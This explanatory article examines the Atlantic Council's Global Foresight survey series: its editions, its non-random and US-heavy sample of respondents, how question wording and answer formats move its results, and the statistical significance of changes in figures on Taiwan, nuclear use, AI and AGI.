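# How the Atlantic Council's Global Foresight Survey Works

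## What the survey is and how each edition is produced

The Global Foresight survey asks strategists and foresight practitioners what the world will look like in ten years. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has run it every autumn since 2022. The Council published the latest results in February 2026 in *Global Foresight 2036*. For that edition, 447 people from 72 countries answered questions about war, nuclear weapons, alliances, the economy, climate, democracy and technology. Peter Engelke, the Council's senior fellow for foresight, writes in the introduction that the series has become the organization's most widely read long-form publication.

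The Atlantic Council was founded in 1961 (Atlantic Council, 2021). On the last page of *Global Foresight 2023* (Atlantic Council, 2023), it describes itself as nonpartisan and says it promotes "constructive US leadership and engagement in international affairs". It therefore has a declared position on some of the survey's topics, especially US alliances. Its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, named after General Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, produces the series. Recent reports state that their authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that neither the Council nor its donors determine the conclusions.

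Foresight is the practice of preparing for several possible futures without claiming to predict which will come. In the 2036 introduction, Engelke calls the future impossible to predict and says the purpose of the exercise is to provoke. By that standard, a foresight report can succeed even if nothing in it happens, provided it leads someone to prepare for something they would otherwise have ignored.

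A forecast is a statement about a defined future event, usually with a probability, that people can later check and score. In the Atlantic Council's *The top 23 risks and opportunities for 2023*, for example, John Herbst, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, put the chance that Vladimir Putin would lose power in 2023 at up to 25 percent. Anyone could check the outcome on 1 January 2024, when Putin was still president. The survey doesn't fit neatly into either forecasting or foresight. Its questions name events and dates, as forecasts do, but respondents mostly agree, disagree or pick from a list. The Council classifies the results as foresight, though it also advertises the report as a "forecast".

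### Five editions, four surveys

The Atlantic Council's series began in December 2021 with *Global Foresight 2022*, which had no survey. In it, Mathew Burrows and Anca Agachi described ten trends and three possible worlds of 2030, Burrows and Robert Manning picked twelve risks and opportunities for the coming year, and Engelke wrote about six little-noticed developments. The survey began with the second edition, so the 2036 report is the fifth edition but contains the fourth survey.

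| Edition | Survey in the field | Respondents | Year asked about | Full results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2023 | Autumn 2022 | 167 | 2033 | 9 January 2023 |
| Global Foresight 2024 | November 2023 | 288 | 2034 | 12 January 2024 |
| Global Foresight 2025 | 15 November to 2 December 2024 | 357 | 2035 | 12 February 2025 |
| Global Foresight 2036 | 14 November to 5 December 2025 | 447 | 2036 | 10 February 2026 |

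Through Global Foresight 2025, the Council named each edition after the year that was about to start or had just started. It named the latest edition, Global Foresight 2036, after the year the survey asks about. Under the old rule, that edition would have been Global Foresight 2026, so no reports are missing between the two.

The Atlantic Council gives no reason for the switch on the launch page of its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), but the editions' contents suggest that a title with the coming year in it no longer fitted. The Council subtitled the first edition a forecast "for the year ahead—and beyond", and the early editions listed risks for the next twelve months. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) has no such list, and its subtitle refers to "the decade ahead".

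If the Council keeps to its calendar, a fifth survey would run in November and December 2026, with results in January or February 2027.

### From questionnaire to report

The Council publishes its questions but doesn't explain how it arrives at them, and it credits nobody with writing the questionnaire in the introductions to the four survey reports. The most likely writer is Paul Kielstra, a freelance analyst and one of the four authors, whose biography says he regularly drafts large surveys. Engelke notes that some questions differ slightly from year to year. The appendix of the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2024* (2024) lists 21 questions after four about the respondent, and several of the 21 are sets of statements to agree or disagree with. Some of the best-known questions are fairly recent. The Council first asked whether the world would be better or worse off in the 2023 round,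 and first asked about another world war in the 2024 round.

The least documented part of the survey is who receives the questionnaire. Engelke writes that the respondents come from "the Atlantic Council network", which could mean resident and nonresident fellows, former officials who speak at events, people on a mailing list, or all of these. None of the four introductions gives the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate or tell whether the 447 respondents were most of those invited or a small, unusually keen minority. The introductions also don't give the number of people who answer in more than one year, which matters when comparing rounds.

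Field dates are better documented, at least for recent editions. The Atlantic Council lists them at the top of the full results for the 2036 edition, which was in the field for 22 days. The previous round took 18. With such a short window, the answers reflect the news at the time. Respondents in 2023 answered weeks after the Hamas attacks of 7 October, those in 2024 just after a US presidential election, and those in 2025 during a US-led push for a settlement in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council acknowledges some of this. Beside the finding that cryptocurrency is the most likely challenger to the dollar, it notes that it ran the survey before a steep fall in the price of Bitcoin. The 2036 results were 67 days old when they were published.

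Mary Kate Aylward, Engelke, Uri Friedman and Kielstra have signed the analysis in every edition. Aylward and Friedman are editors at the Council with backgrounds in magazine journalism. Kielstra has a doctorate in modern history and a graduate diploma in economics, and is the only one of the four whose biography mentions survey work.

The survey team mostly counts the answers, compares the counts with earlier years, and checks how people who gave one answer responded to other questions. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported, for instance, that 48 percent of all respondents expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and that the share rose to 63 percent among those who also expected a world war. The statistical analysis is harder to follow. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reported "no statistically significant difference"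 between men and women, age groups, nationalities or fields of employment on whether the world would be worse off, but did not name the test or the threshold.

For every report, the authors then select the survey's "ten biggest findings", regardless of how many questions were asked that year. They do not explain what makes a finding big. Some of the ten combine several results. The first finding of the 2036 edition, for example, covers China's economic rise, an attack on Taiwan and a third world war. Other results are left out. In the first survey, 142 people answered a question on whether economic inequality between countries would increase or decrease, but the result appears only in the appendix. The chart there is of little use because it sorts the answers into "agree" and "disagree", which do not fit the question.

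Since the 2025 edition the Council has also printed comments from experts beside the findings, and in the 2036 edition each of the ten findings has at least one. The commentators have seen the results, and some disagree with them. For example, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the world's leading economic power in 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Council's GeoEconomics Center reply that the experts are "very likely wrong", and estimate that at 2025 growth rates China would not pass the United States in nominal GDP until 2041. The comments are among the more useful parts of the report, but each is the opinion of one or two people, most of them Council staff or fellows, and not a survey result. Matthew Kroenig, who comments on the finding about democracy and international institutions, is also director of the Scowcroft Center and editor-in-chief of the paper series in which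 the report appears.

The web version comes first, with an article on the findings and a separate page of full results. The PDF can follow much later. The first survey's PDF came out four months after the web version, so Engelke's team added a warning that events might already have turned out differently from what the authors expected.

The Council describes the appendix of that PDF as "raw survey data", but it contains only the percentages for each question and the number of people who answered, with no individual responses. A reader can check that 14 percent of respondents expected Russia to use a nuclear weapon, but nobody outside the project can check the figures for subgroups, such as the 41 percent of those expecting an Iranian bomb who also expected a Saudi one.

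The appendix is still worth reading because it gives the number of answers and can be used to find mistakes in the main text. The first survey had 167 respondents, but between 133 and 151 of them answered any given question about the future. In the same PDF, the chart on a Chinese attack on Taiwan appears under the question about a war between Russia and NATO, and only the appendix has the right heading. The chapter also lists 147 and 149 respondents for the two main nuclear questions, while the appendix lists 149 and 147. These errors don't change any headline figure, but they suggest light proofreading.

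### What the Council publishes beside the survey

A line quoted from "Global Foresight" may not come from the survey, because every edition also includes material written by Council staff or invited authors.

The only companion piece published with every edition is a set of six "snow leopards". Engelke coined the term in *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2022* for a "known but underappreciated" phenomenon that, like the animal, was there before anyone noticed it. Since the second edition, the Council's younger staff have chosen and written the entries. Past picks include super-reflective white paint, the strategic position of the island state of Palau, and, in 2036, neurotechnology that could read a person's thoughts. The Atlantic Council introduced the 2023 set as prompts and "not predictions". Snow leopards have no probabilities attached, and nobody votes on them.

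The written scenarios are also foresight in the strict sense. The 2025 edition has three, each a story set in 2035. In one, China has eclipsed the United States. In another, climate change has driven hundreds of millions of people abroad, with grim results. In the third, the present international order has managed to survive. The stories describe different futures, as is normal for the genre. Engelke presented them as a new feature, although the first edition had already sketched three worlds of 2030. The 2036 edition replaced them with edited excerpts from three video conversations about the future of artificial intelligence.

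The yearly list of risks and opportunities does make forecasts. It appeared in the first three editions and looked one year ahead. The best-documented list, for 2023, has twelve risks and eleven opportunities. The Council released it on 23 December 2022, shortly before the first survey. The heads of the Council's sixteen programs and centers wrote it under their own names, whereas the survey collects answers anonymously from a much larger group.

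Each of the 23 scenarios has a probability, and "medium" stands for a 50/50 chance within the year. The Atlantic Council (2022) says in its press release that the sixteen leaders held a forecasting exercise in late 2022, but not whether they voted on the probabilities, averaged their estimates or left each number to the person writing the entry. The wording of some entries suggests that the writers chose the numbers themselves. Herbst writes in the first person when he puts the chance of the United States and its allies giving up on Ukraine at under 10 percent. Lipsky gives "roughly 15 percent" for a faster move away from the dollar. Kroenig gives no figure in his text but calls it very likely that Iran will become a de facto nuclear-weapons state in 2023.

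The other two lists came about differently. Burrows and Manning drew on their years at the US National Intelligence Council to rank their scenarios for 2022 by importance and give each a probability on the same scale, according to the summary in the Stimson Center's *The top twelve global risks opportunities for 2022*. For 2024, the Atlantic Council described a "miniature foresight exercise" in which the writers reviewed recent trends, consulted the Council's experts, rated each scenario from low to high and listed them in no particular order.

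The list and the survey should be read separately, as their forecasts about Taiwan show. In the survey of late 2022, 70 percent of respondents agreed that China would try to retake the island by force within ten years. In the list, which came out seventeen days before those results, David Shullman, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia, saw no serious signs of such an attempt in the coming year and warned instead of a crisis short of war. Both can be right, because the survey counted many people's views about a decade, while Shullman gave one analyst's judgment about the next twelve months.

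## Who answers, and how the mix of respondents shapes the results

The respondents come from the Atlantic Council's own network, so they are a non-probability sample, meaning they weren't drawn at random from a defined population. Who takes part depends on whom the Council knows and who is willing to answer. With a random sample, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to stray from the true figure for the population, but they can't do that here. The population is also undefined. There is no register of the world's geostrategists, so nobody knows how many of them are American, female or over fifty.

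Neither the introductions nor the full results give the number of invitations or repeat respondents. The full results contain only charts and the survey's field dates, with no mention of weighting.

The response rate matters because people who ignore a survey may think differently from those who answer it. Suppose that 40 percent of those who answered expect a world war, but only 20 percent of those who ignored the invitation do. If the Council invited 600 people, about three-quarters answered, and 35 percent of everyone invited would expect a world war. If it invited 9,000, one in twenty answered, and the share would be 21 percent. These numbers are invented, but nothing the Council has published rules out either case.

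The lack of weighting is easier to defend. To weight a survey, analysts count some answers more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the population. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), for example, covered 36,405 adults in 34 countries. Analysts can weight a poll of the general public like this one because censuses show how many women or young people each country has. No census of strategists exists, so the Council would have to guess at the right proportions.

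Without the number of repeat respondents, a reader can't tell whether results changed between two surveys because people changed their minds or because different people answered. A country-by-country comparison of the citizenship tables from the last two surveys shows that at least 122 of the latest 447 respondents (27 percent) must not have answered the previous one, because their countries had fewer respondents then, or none. This assumes that nobody reported a different citizenship the second time.

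### Mostly American, male and over fifty

| Edition | Respondents | US citizens | Citizens of other countries | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2023 | 167 | about 100 | about 67 | about 60% |
| Global Foresight 2024 | 288 | about 173 | about 115 | 60% |
| Global Foresight 2025 | 357 | 195 | 162 | 55% |
| Global Foresight 2036 | 447 | 231 | 216 | 52% |

The number of respondents from outside the United States has roughly tripled in three years. Respondents to the 2036 edition come from 72 countries, the most so far, but 33 of those countries have a single respondent each. Canada has 19 and Colombia 11. South, East and Southeast Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, have 14 respondents in total, including four Indians, two Japanese, two Taiwanese and one Chinese citizen.

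The latest sample includes no Russians, although the questions cover how the war in Ukraine will end, whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon and whether it will break apart. For the 2025 edition, the Atlantic Council lists one Russian and no Chinese citizens. That edition also had nobody from Taiwan, Israel, Japan or South Korea, although its questions covered a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Israel's future relations with the Palestinians, and Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons.

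Citizenship is a crude guide to what people know. The table would list an American who has spent a career in Beijing only as an American, even though that person may understand Chinese policy better than many Chinese citizens do. But a sample with one Chinese citizen can't show whether strategists in China see the next decade differently. The 36 percent of respondents who expect Russia to break up are likewise all outside observers.

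*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) gives only rough figures for sex and age, with about three-quarters of respondents male and a similar share over 50. The 2024 edition, by Aylward and colleagues, gives a more detailed age breakdown: 10 percent of respondents were 18 to 35, 23 percent were 36 to 50, 37 percent were 51 to 65, and 29 percent were 66 or older. About two-thirds were over 50 in 2024, so the sample seems to have grown older since.

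The 2024 edition also reports that 27 percent of respondents worked in the private sector, 18 percent at nonprofits, 16 percent at universities and other educational institutions, 16 percent in government, 14 percent in independent consulting, and 4 percent at multilateral institutions. These categories don't show what respondents are experts in. An energy trader and a defense analyst can both work in the private sector, and both answer the questions on Taiwan, the dollar and the United Nations.

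The reports acknowledge much of this. In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues write that the data reflect "mostly US perspectives" and warn that respondents' relative confidence in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Group of Seven may come from the "largely Western perspective of our survey pool". More than half of all respondents expected the IMF to be at least somewhat capable of doing its job in 2034, but only 36 percent of Latin Americans did. The two later reports say that respondents "skewed male and older". The subtitles leave out these caveats and present the results as what the world could look like "according to nearly 450 experts".

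The Council's network lets it survey, in about three weeks, several hundred people who follow subjects such as nuclear proliferation or Security Council reform for a living. A random poll of the public would reach hardly any. Some of these respondents also help make policy, so a diplomat in Beijing or Taipei has reason to care if officials in Washington and Europe increasingly expect a war over Taiwan, whether or not the officials are right. The survey is better evidence of what people in the Council's network think than of what experts worldwide think.

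### What a different mix would do

How much the skew matters depends on the question. The size of each group in the sample affects the published total only when the groups answer differently.

In the 2036 edition, the Atlantic Council compares respondents from the Global South, its shorthand for countries outside the wealthiest industrialized group, with everyone else. Global South respondents made up 18 percent of the sample, and 76 percent of them expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, against 54 percent of the others. Multiplying each figure by its group's share of the sample and adding the results gives 58 percent (0.18 × 76 + 0.82 × 54). This matches the published total, which suggests that the Council did not weight answers by region. If the two groups had equal weight, the total would be 65 percent.

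The table below shows the same calculation for four more questions. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the group results.

| Expectation | Global South | Everyone else | Actual mix | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is the top economic power | 76 | 54 | 58 | 65 |
| The US is the top military power | 60 | 76 | 73 | 68 |
| The war in Ukraine ends on terms favorable to Russia | 46 | 31 | 34 | 38.5 |
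| Another world war breaks out | 48 | 40 | 41 | 44 |
| The US breaks up internally | 22 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

Weighting the groups equally, instead of by their actual shares, shifts each total by about a third of the gap between the groups. The China figure, with a 22-point gap, moves by 7 points, and the world war figure, with an 8-point gap, moves by less than 3. No figure in the table crosses 50 percent, so on these questions the regional skew changes the size of a majority or minority but not which side is larger.

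Equal weights are only a test, and have no better claim to be correct than the actual mix. The Global South group has about 81 members, so each of their answers would count four and a half times as much as anyone else's. Latin America and the Caribbean supply 54 percent of the group, or 44 people, including more Colombians than citizens of India, Pakistan, Indonesia and China combined. The Council doesn't list the group's countries, but the total is hard to reach without Turkey, a NATO member with eight respondents. Extra weight would increase the group's influence without adding the views of Indian and Chinese strategists who never answered.

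Still, some of the regional difference in the 2036 edition is probably genuine, because the earlier 2024 edition showed a gap in the same direction. In that survey, Aylward and colleagues found that 30 percent of Latin American respondents expected the United States to break up within ten years, compared with 9 percent of the others. The sample included only about 32 Latin Americans, so the 30 percent represents roughly ten people. James Mazzarella, who directs the Council's Freedom and Prosperity Center, suggests that people who have lived with weak institutions may be quicker to see political discord as a threat to a country's unity.

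Age made a bigger difference to the overall result on artificial intelligence. In the 2024 edition, 39 percent of respondents under fifty expected AI to have a good effect on global affairs over the next decade and 52 percent expected a bad one. Among those over fifty, 56 percent expected a good effect and 33 percent a bad one. Because the older group was twice as large, the published result was fairly optimistic, at 51 percent good to 38 percent bad. If the two age groups had been weighted equally, it would have been 47.5 to 42.5. If the younger group had been twice the size of the older one, about 45 percent would have expected a good effect and 46 percent a bad one.

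The authors guess that younger people may see the dangers of new technology more clearly, or may worry more about losing their jobs to it. Something other than age could also explain the gap. Private-sector respondents were much more positive about AI than the rest, and men were more positive than women. If older respondents were more likely to be men working in the private sector, part of the age gap would be due to sex or occupation. The Council publishes results for only one trait at a time, so outsiders can't separate these effects.

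Women and men differed most in the 2025 edition. Aylward and colleagues report that 61 percent of women and 44 percent of men expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, compared with 48 percent of all respondents. The report's main text omits the share of women, but it can be estimated from these figures as (48 − 44) ÷ (61 − 44), or about a quarter. With equal numbers of women and men, the total would have been about 52 or 53 percent, and the report's heading would have needed to change from "nearly half" to "more than half". Women were also less likely than men to expect the United States to be the dominant military power (58 percent versus 76 percent).

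A skew in where respondents work can also affect the results, though it would need to be large. In the 2024 edition, climate change was the most-cited threat to global prosperity, chosen by 37 percent of respondents, ahead of war between major powers at 25 percent. Among private-sector respondents, more chose war (32 percent) than climate change (23 percent), but they made up only 27 percent of the sample. If each group's answers stayed the same, that share would have had to exceed two-thirds for war to come first overall.

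### Taiwan and sampling noise

The Council has asked in all four surveys whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. The share who agreed was 70 percent in 2022, 50 percent in 2023, 65 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025.

In the 2036 edition, the Atlantic Council gives the last three figures and describes them as "signaling an increasing likelihood of this scenario materializing". It leaves out the first figure, 70 percent. The Council certainly knew of it, since two years earlier Aylward and colleagues had listed the fall from 70 to 50 percent among their ten findings, under a heading about "growing doubts" that China would seize the island. Across all four figures, the share fell sharply and then returned to where it began.

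The latest rise is also small enough to be noise. Even in a random sample, the result varies with who is picked, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a percentage, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who agreed and n is the number of respondents. That comes to 2.5 points for 65 percent of 357 people and 2.2 points for 70 percent of 447. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, about 3.3 points, so the 5-point rise is 1.5 standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, two random samples of these sizes would differ by at least 5 points about 13 percent of the time.

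This calculation understates the survey's possible error in one respect, because it ignores errors that come from who is invited and who chooses to answer. But if many of the same people answered in both years, chance would play a smaller part than the formula assumes. The Council could settle that second point by publishing how many people answered both surveys.

The earlier drop from 70 to 50 percent and the rise from 50 to 65 percent were too large to be sampling noise, at about four standard errors each. The national mix can't explain the drop either, since Americans made up about 60 percent of both samples. Part of the rise came from a smaller undecided group. In the year after the 2023 survey, agreement rose from 50 to 65 percent, but disagreement fell only from 30 to 24 percent. The other 9 points came from the undecided share, which fell from 20 to 11 percent.

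The share of respondents who "strongly agree" that China will attack rose from 15 to 21 percent between the last two surveys. The increase is about 2.2 standard errors, and in random samples a change that large would appear by chance less than 3 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence of a recent change than the headline figure, which the Council mentions first.

The 22-point gap between the Global South and other respondents on China's economy passes the same test, at about four standard errors. The 8-point gap on world war does not, at only 1.3 standard errors, because one of the two groups is so small. The Atlantic Council's write-up still lists both among the ways in which the Global South differs "significantly" from the North.

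The phrase "in significant ways" need not refer to a statistical test, but many readers will take it that way. The 17-point gaps by age on AI and by sex on nuclear use are each about 2.8 standard errors, so either is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Both still call for some caution, because there were dozens of questions and several ways of dividing the sample to choose from, and that many comparisons will produce a few large gaps by chance.

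## How the questions are put, and how wording moves the answers

The share of respondents who expect an event also depends on how the Council asks about it. Respondents can choose only from the listed answers, and since 2022 the Council has reworded several questions and changed some of the answer lists.

### The response formats

The Taiwan question asks respondents whether they agree with the statement that China will "attempt to retake Taiwan by force" within ten years. They can agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or say they don't know. The headline figure combines those who agree strongly with those who agree somewhat. In the 2023 edition, the Atlantic Council reported 70 percent agreement, made up of 12 percent who agreed strongly and 58 percent who agreed somewhat. In the 2036 edition, those shares were 21 and 49 percent. The statement doesn't specify whether a blockade, or the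 seizure of a small outlying island, would count.

Respondents choose one answer from a list when asked about the biggest threat to global prosperity. One threat's share of the answers can rise only if another's falls, and a person who fears war and climate change equally has to leave one of them out.

Other questions allow several answers. In the 2023 edition, the Council asked which actors, if any, would use a nuclear weapon within ten years. The options were seven countries, "other state or a non-state actor", no one, and "don't know". Some people chose more than one actor, so the shares add up to 109 percent.

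Some follow-up questions apply to only part of the sample. In the 2036 edition, Aylward and colleagues report that, among respondents who expected a world war, 43 percent thought it would start in Taiwan or the East or South China Sea, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. Only about 41 percent of all respondents expected such a war, so those who named Taiwan or the two seas make up about 18 percent of the whole sample.

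Open questions, which people answer in their own words, are rarer. For the 2023 edition the Council asked respondents to name the biggest global risks that get too little attention, and 10 percent mentioned nuclear proliferation or a war with weapons of mass destruction. The Council published no other result from this question and left it out of the appendix. In the same survey 31 percent expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon when asked directly, so an open question seems to measure what is on people's minds more than what they expect. Open answers can also be hard to interpret. Some respondents listed Hungary, Turkey and Russia as democracies likely to become autocratic, and others listed them as autocracies likely to become democratic, because they disagreed about whether these countries are democracies now.

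The Atlantic Council didn't ask for a probability in any of the questions in the appendices of the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the accounts of the two later surveys report none. The closest is a question in the first survey about how many global economic crises on the scale of 2008–2009 the world would go through by 2033. Five percent answered none, 76 percent one, and 19 percent two or more. Respondents gave their best guess at the number but didn't say how sure they were.

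### Risks and opportunities

Since the 2024 edition, the Council has asked about threats to prosperity, which is the closest it comes to asking for the top global risk in general. In the 2036 edition, 30 percent chose war between major powers, 17 percent climate change, 14 percent job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI, and 5 percent declining trade due to protectionism. The account of the findings omits what the remaining third chose.

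War came first mainly because climate change fell. War had already drawn 25 percent in the 2024 edition and 28 percent in the 2025 edition, while climate change dropped to about half its earlier share. Respondents still expected the climate to warm. More than 80 percent thought that at least one year in the coming decade would be 2 degrees Celsius or more above preindustrial levels, and 64 percent expected a war fought at least partly over fresh water. Kathleen Euler of the Council's Climate Resilience Center suggests that crowded headlines make climate change feel remote. When people can name only one threat, they can also choose a newer worry over an older one that they consider as serious as before.

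The questions about opportunities are less direct. The main one is in which field global cooperation will expand most. Climate change drew 42 percent in the 2023 edition, 49 percent in the 2024 edition, and only 19 percent in the 2036 edition, just behind technology governance at 20 percent. The wording assumes that cooperation will grow in some field, though respondents can pick "none of the above", as 7 percent did in the first survey. Technology governance, climate change and nuclear nonproliferation (4 percent) together account for only 43 percent of the latest answers. If many of the other respondents chose "none", the main finding would be that respondents have lost faith in cooperation generally, but the report on the latest survey doesn't give that figure.

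The broadest question is whether the world will be better or worse off in a decade. In the last three editions, 60, 62 and 63 percent said worse off, and 40, 38 and 37 percent said better off. The 3-point rise in pessimism is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Each pair adds up to 100, leaving no share for "about the same" or "don't know". Many people choose a middle answer when the Council offers one. In the 2025 edition, Aylward and colleagues found that 37 percent expected the state of global democracy to stay much as it was. If this question had a similar option, the pessimists might no longer be a majority.

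### What the survey asks about AI

In its last three surveys, the Council asked whether AI would, on balance, have a positive or negative effect on global affairs over the next ten years.

| Edition | Positive | Negative | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Global Foresight 2025 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| Global Foresight 2036 | 56% | 32% | 12% |

The table gives little support for the claim by Aylward and colleagues, in the 2036 edition, that concerns about AI's impact "mount". The negative share rose by 3 points in a year, less than one standard error, and is still below the 38 percent of two years earlier. The evidence is stronger that worry about the economic effects grew. The share who chose job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to prosperity rose from 6 to 14 percent, or nearly four standard errors. But the wording is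 "technology such as AI", so people worried about other kinds of automation could have chosen it too.

The Council has also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist within ten years, using two different definitions. The 2023 edition defined AGI as computers and machines "exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity". Fifty-eight percent agreed that it would exist by 2033 (15 percent strongly and 43 percent somewhat), 31 percent disagreed and 11 percent didn't know. The 2036 edition defined it as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", and again 58 percent expected it.

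The two figures match, but the second definition is much stricter. A chatbot that writes decent poems could arguably meet the first, but it would fail the second if it had one serious gap in its abilities. If respondents' views of AI had stayed the same, the stricter definition should have lowered the figure. It didn't, which suggests that respondents now expect more from AI than in 2022, though the make-up of the sample also changed. The Council's own technology staff differ on how likely AGI is. In the 2036 edition, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Council's technology programs, says it isn't certain that current methods will lead to AGI, while her colleague Graham Brookie calls it "highly likely" that "we achieve general artificial intelligence".

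The published questions don't cover whether people could lose control of AI or whether it could cause a catastrophe. The appendices of the first two surveys contain no such question, and the findings of the later two mention none. In the 2024 edition, Aylward and colleagues refer to talk of a "superintelligent force beyond human control" and then report that respondents "feel reasonably good" about AI. But the question was about AI's overall effect. Someone who expects great advances in medicine but sees a small chance of disaster could reasonably answer "positive". The survey therefore can't show how many respondents worry about losing control of AI, or how much they worry.

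### When the wording changes

In the 2023 edition, respondents who expected nuclear terrorism had to choose "other state or a non-state actor". In 2024 the Council added an option for terrorist groups, and the share who expected one to use a nuclear weapon rose from 3 to 20 percent. Aylward and colleagues acknowledge that the new option "may account for some" of the difference. It probably accounts for most of it, because the share who expected anyone to use a nuclear weapon rose only from 31 to 37 percent.

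In the 2024 edition, the Council asked a detailed question about Ukraine's situation in 2034, and 48 percent of respondents expected the country to control the territory it held before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A year later the Council asked how the war would end, and only 4 percent expected terms largely favorable to Ukraine. Aylward and colleagues note that the questions differed, but still describe the earlier answers as more optimistic. Respondents may well have become more pessimistic, but these figures can't show by how much. Someone who expected Ukraine to recover its pre-2022 territory, with Crimea still in Russian hands, could fairly have called that outcome a "frozen conflict" in the later survey.

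The first two surveys asked whether the world would have more or fewer democracies. Since the 2025 edition, respondents have chosen among a "democratic depression", a "democratic renaissance" and little change from today's "democratic recession". The authors say that the old and new results aren't directly comparable. The two latest surveys can be compared more safely, and they show a slight recovery in optimism. The share expecting a depression slipped from just under half to 44 percent, while the share expecting a renaissance rose from 17 to 24 percent (about 2.5 standard errors), a rise the 2036 account doesn't mention.

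The questions on global institutions changed in two successive years. Respondents to the 2024 edition rated how capable each institution would be of doing its job in 2034. In the 2025 edition they said whether it would be more or less capable than today, and in the 2036 edition whether it would be more or less influential. More than half of respondents to the 2024 edition expected the IMF to be at least somewhat capable, and 41 percent of respondents to the 2025 edition expected it to become less capable. These results are compatible, because a respondent could expect the IMF to become less capable than today but still be at least somewhat capable.

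A less obvious change affects the results on American power. In the 2024 edition, according to the Atlantic Council, respondents ticked the fields in which the United States would be "the world's dominant power". The 2036 results instead show which of several powers respondents expect to lead in each field. Between the 2025 and 2036 editions, the US share fell from 49 to 33 percent for the economy but rose from 24 to 38 percent for diplomacy. The diplomacy figure probably rose because a country can lead a field without dominating it. A 14-point jump in confidence in American diplomacy would be surprising in a year of tariffs and disputes with allies. The new format may also explain part of the drop in the economic figure, since respondents could now choose China directly.

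### Percentages of whom?

Comparing percentages across editions requires knowing each one's base, the group it is calculated from. In the 2036 edition, 85 percent of respondents expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons, and 66 percent of that group named Iran, which is 56 percent of all respondents (0.85 × 66). The 2025 edition gave the figures for individual countries as shares of all respondents, so the 2036 figures need to be converted before the two are compared.

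| Expected to acquire nuclear weapons | 2036 edition, of those expecting proliferation | 2036 edition, of everyone | 2025 edition, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 66% | 56% | just under 75% |
| Saudi Arabia | 53% | 45% | about 40% |
| South Korea | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| Japan | 37% | 31% | 29% |

On the same base, the figure for Iran fell by more than 15 points, while the other three held steady or rose slightly. Aylward and colleagues interpret the Iran result as a sign that respondents don't think the Israeli and American attacks of 2025 ended Iran's nuclear ambitions. Most respondents still expect an Iranian bomb, but the converted figures suggest that the attacks, or something else that year, changed many minds. Comparing 66 percent directly with the earlier figure shows only about half the drop.

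The share of respondents who expect nuclear proliferation has barely changed, at 84 percent in the 2024 edition, 88 percent in the 2025 edition and 85 percent in the 2036 edition. In the first survey, about 77 percent named a new nuclear state, but 10 percent answered "don't know". Without them, the share would have been about 86 percent.

The list of countries may matter more. The 2023 edition listed Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan, and only 7 percent chose "other". Among those expecting proliferation in the 2036 edition, about 30 percent named Turkey (roughly a quarter of all respondents) and 24 percent named Germany. That edition suggests that doubts about American protection explain the figures for NATO members. This is plausible, but if Turkey and Germany are now on the list, listing them could have raised their numbers, as it seems to have done for terrorist groups.

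Sometimes readers have to work out which respondents a percentage is based on. In the 2036 account, 35 percent of Global South respondents expected a world war to start in the Middle East, against 8 percent of the others. If this were 35 percent of all the roughly 81 Global South respondents, it would be 28 people, more than the 24 or so in the entire survey who gave that answer. The figure must therefore be based on the 39 or so Global South respondents who expected a world war, and it represents about 14 people.

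### The fall in expected nuclear use

The share of respondents who expect somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48 to 22 percent in a single year. This drop, about eight standard errors, is the largest change in the survey's recent history. All figures in the table are percentages of all respondents.

| Edition | Somebody will use one | Nobody will | Russia will | North Korea will | A terrorist group will |
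|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2023 | 31 | 58 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Global Foresight 2024 | 37 | over 60 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Global Foresight 2025 | 48 | 52 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Global Foresight 2036 | 22 | 78 | 15 | 10 | 8 |

In the first survey, 11 percent answered "don't know". In the last two editions, the first two columns add up to 100, so the results no longer include that answer. Without the undecided, the first figure would have been 35 percent, and the rise to 37 percent a year later would have been only about two points.

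Aylward and colleagues suggest that the latest fall is because respondents now think particular actors are less likely to use a nuclear weapon. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist, thinks the fall may reflect less concern about Russia using one in Ukraine. News could also have raised the earlier figure. In November 2024, four days after that survey opened, Vladimir Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the conditions for Russian nuclear use.

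But Russia accounts for only part of the fall. The share for North Korea fell from 24 to 10 percent, for terrorist groups from 19 to 8 percent, and for Israel from 12 to 5 percent, each a drop of about 58 percent. It is unlikely that three such different actors came to seem less dangerous by the same proportion in the same year.

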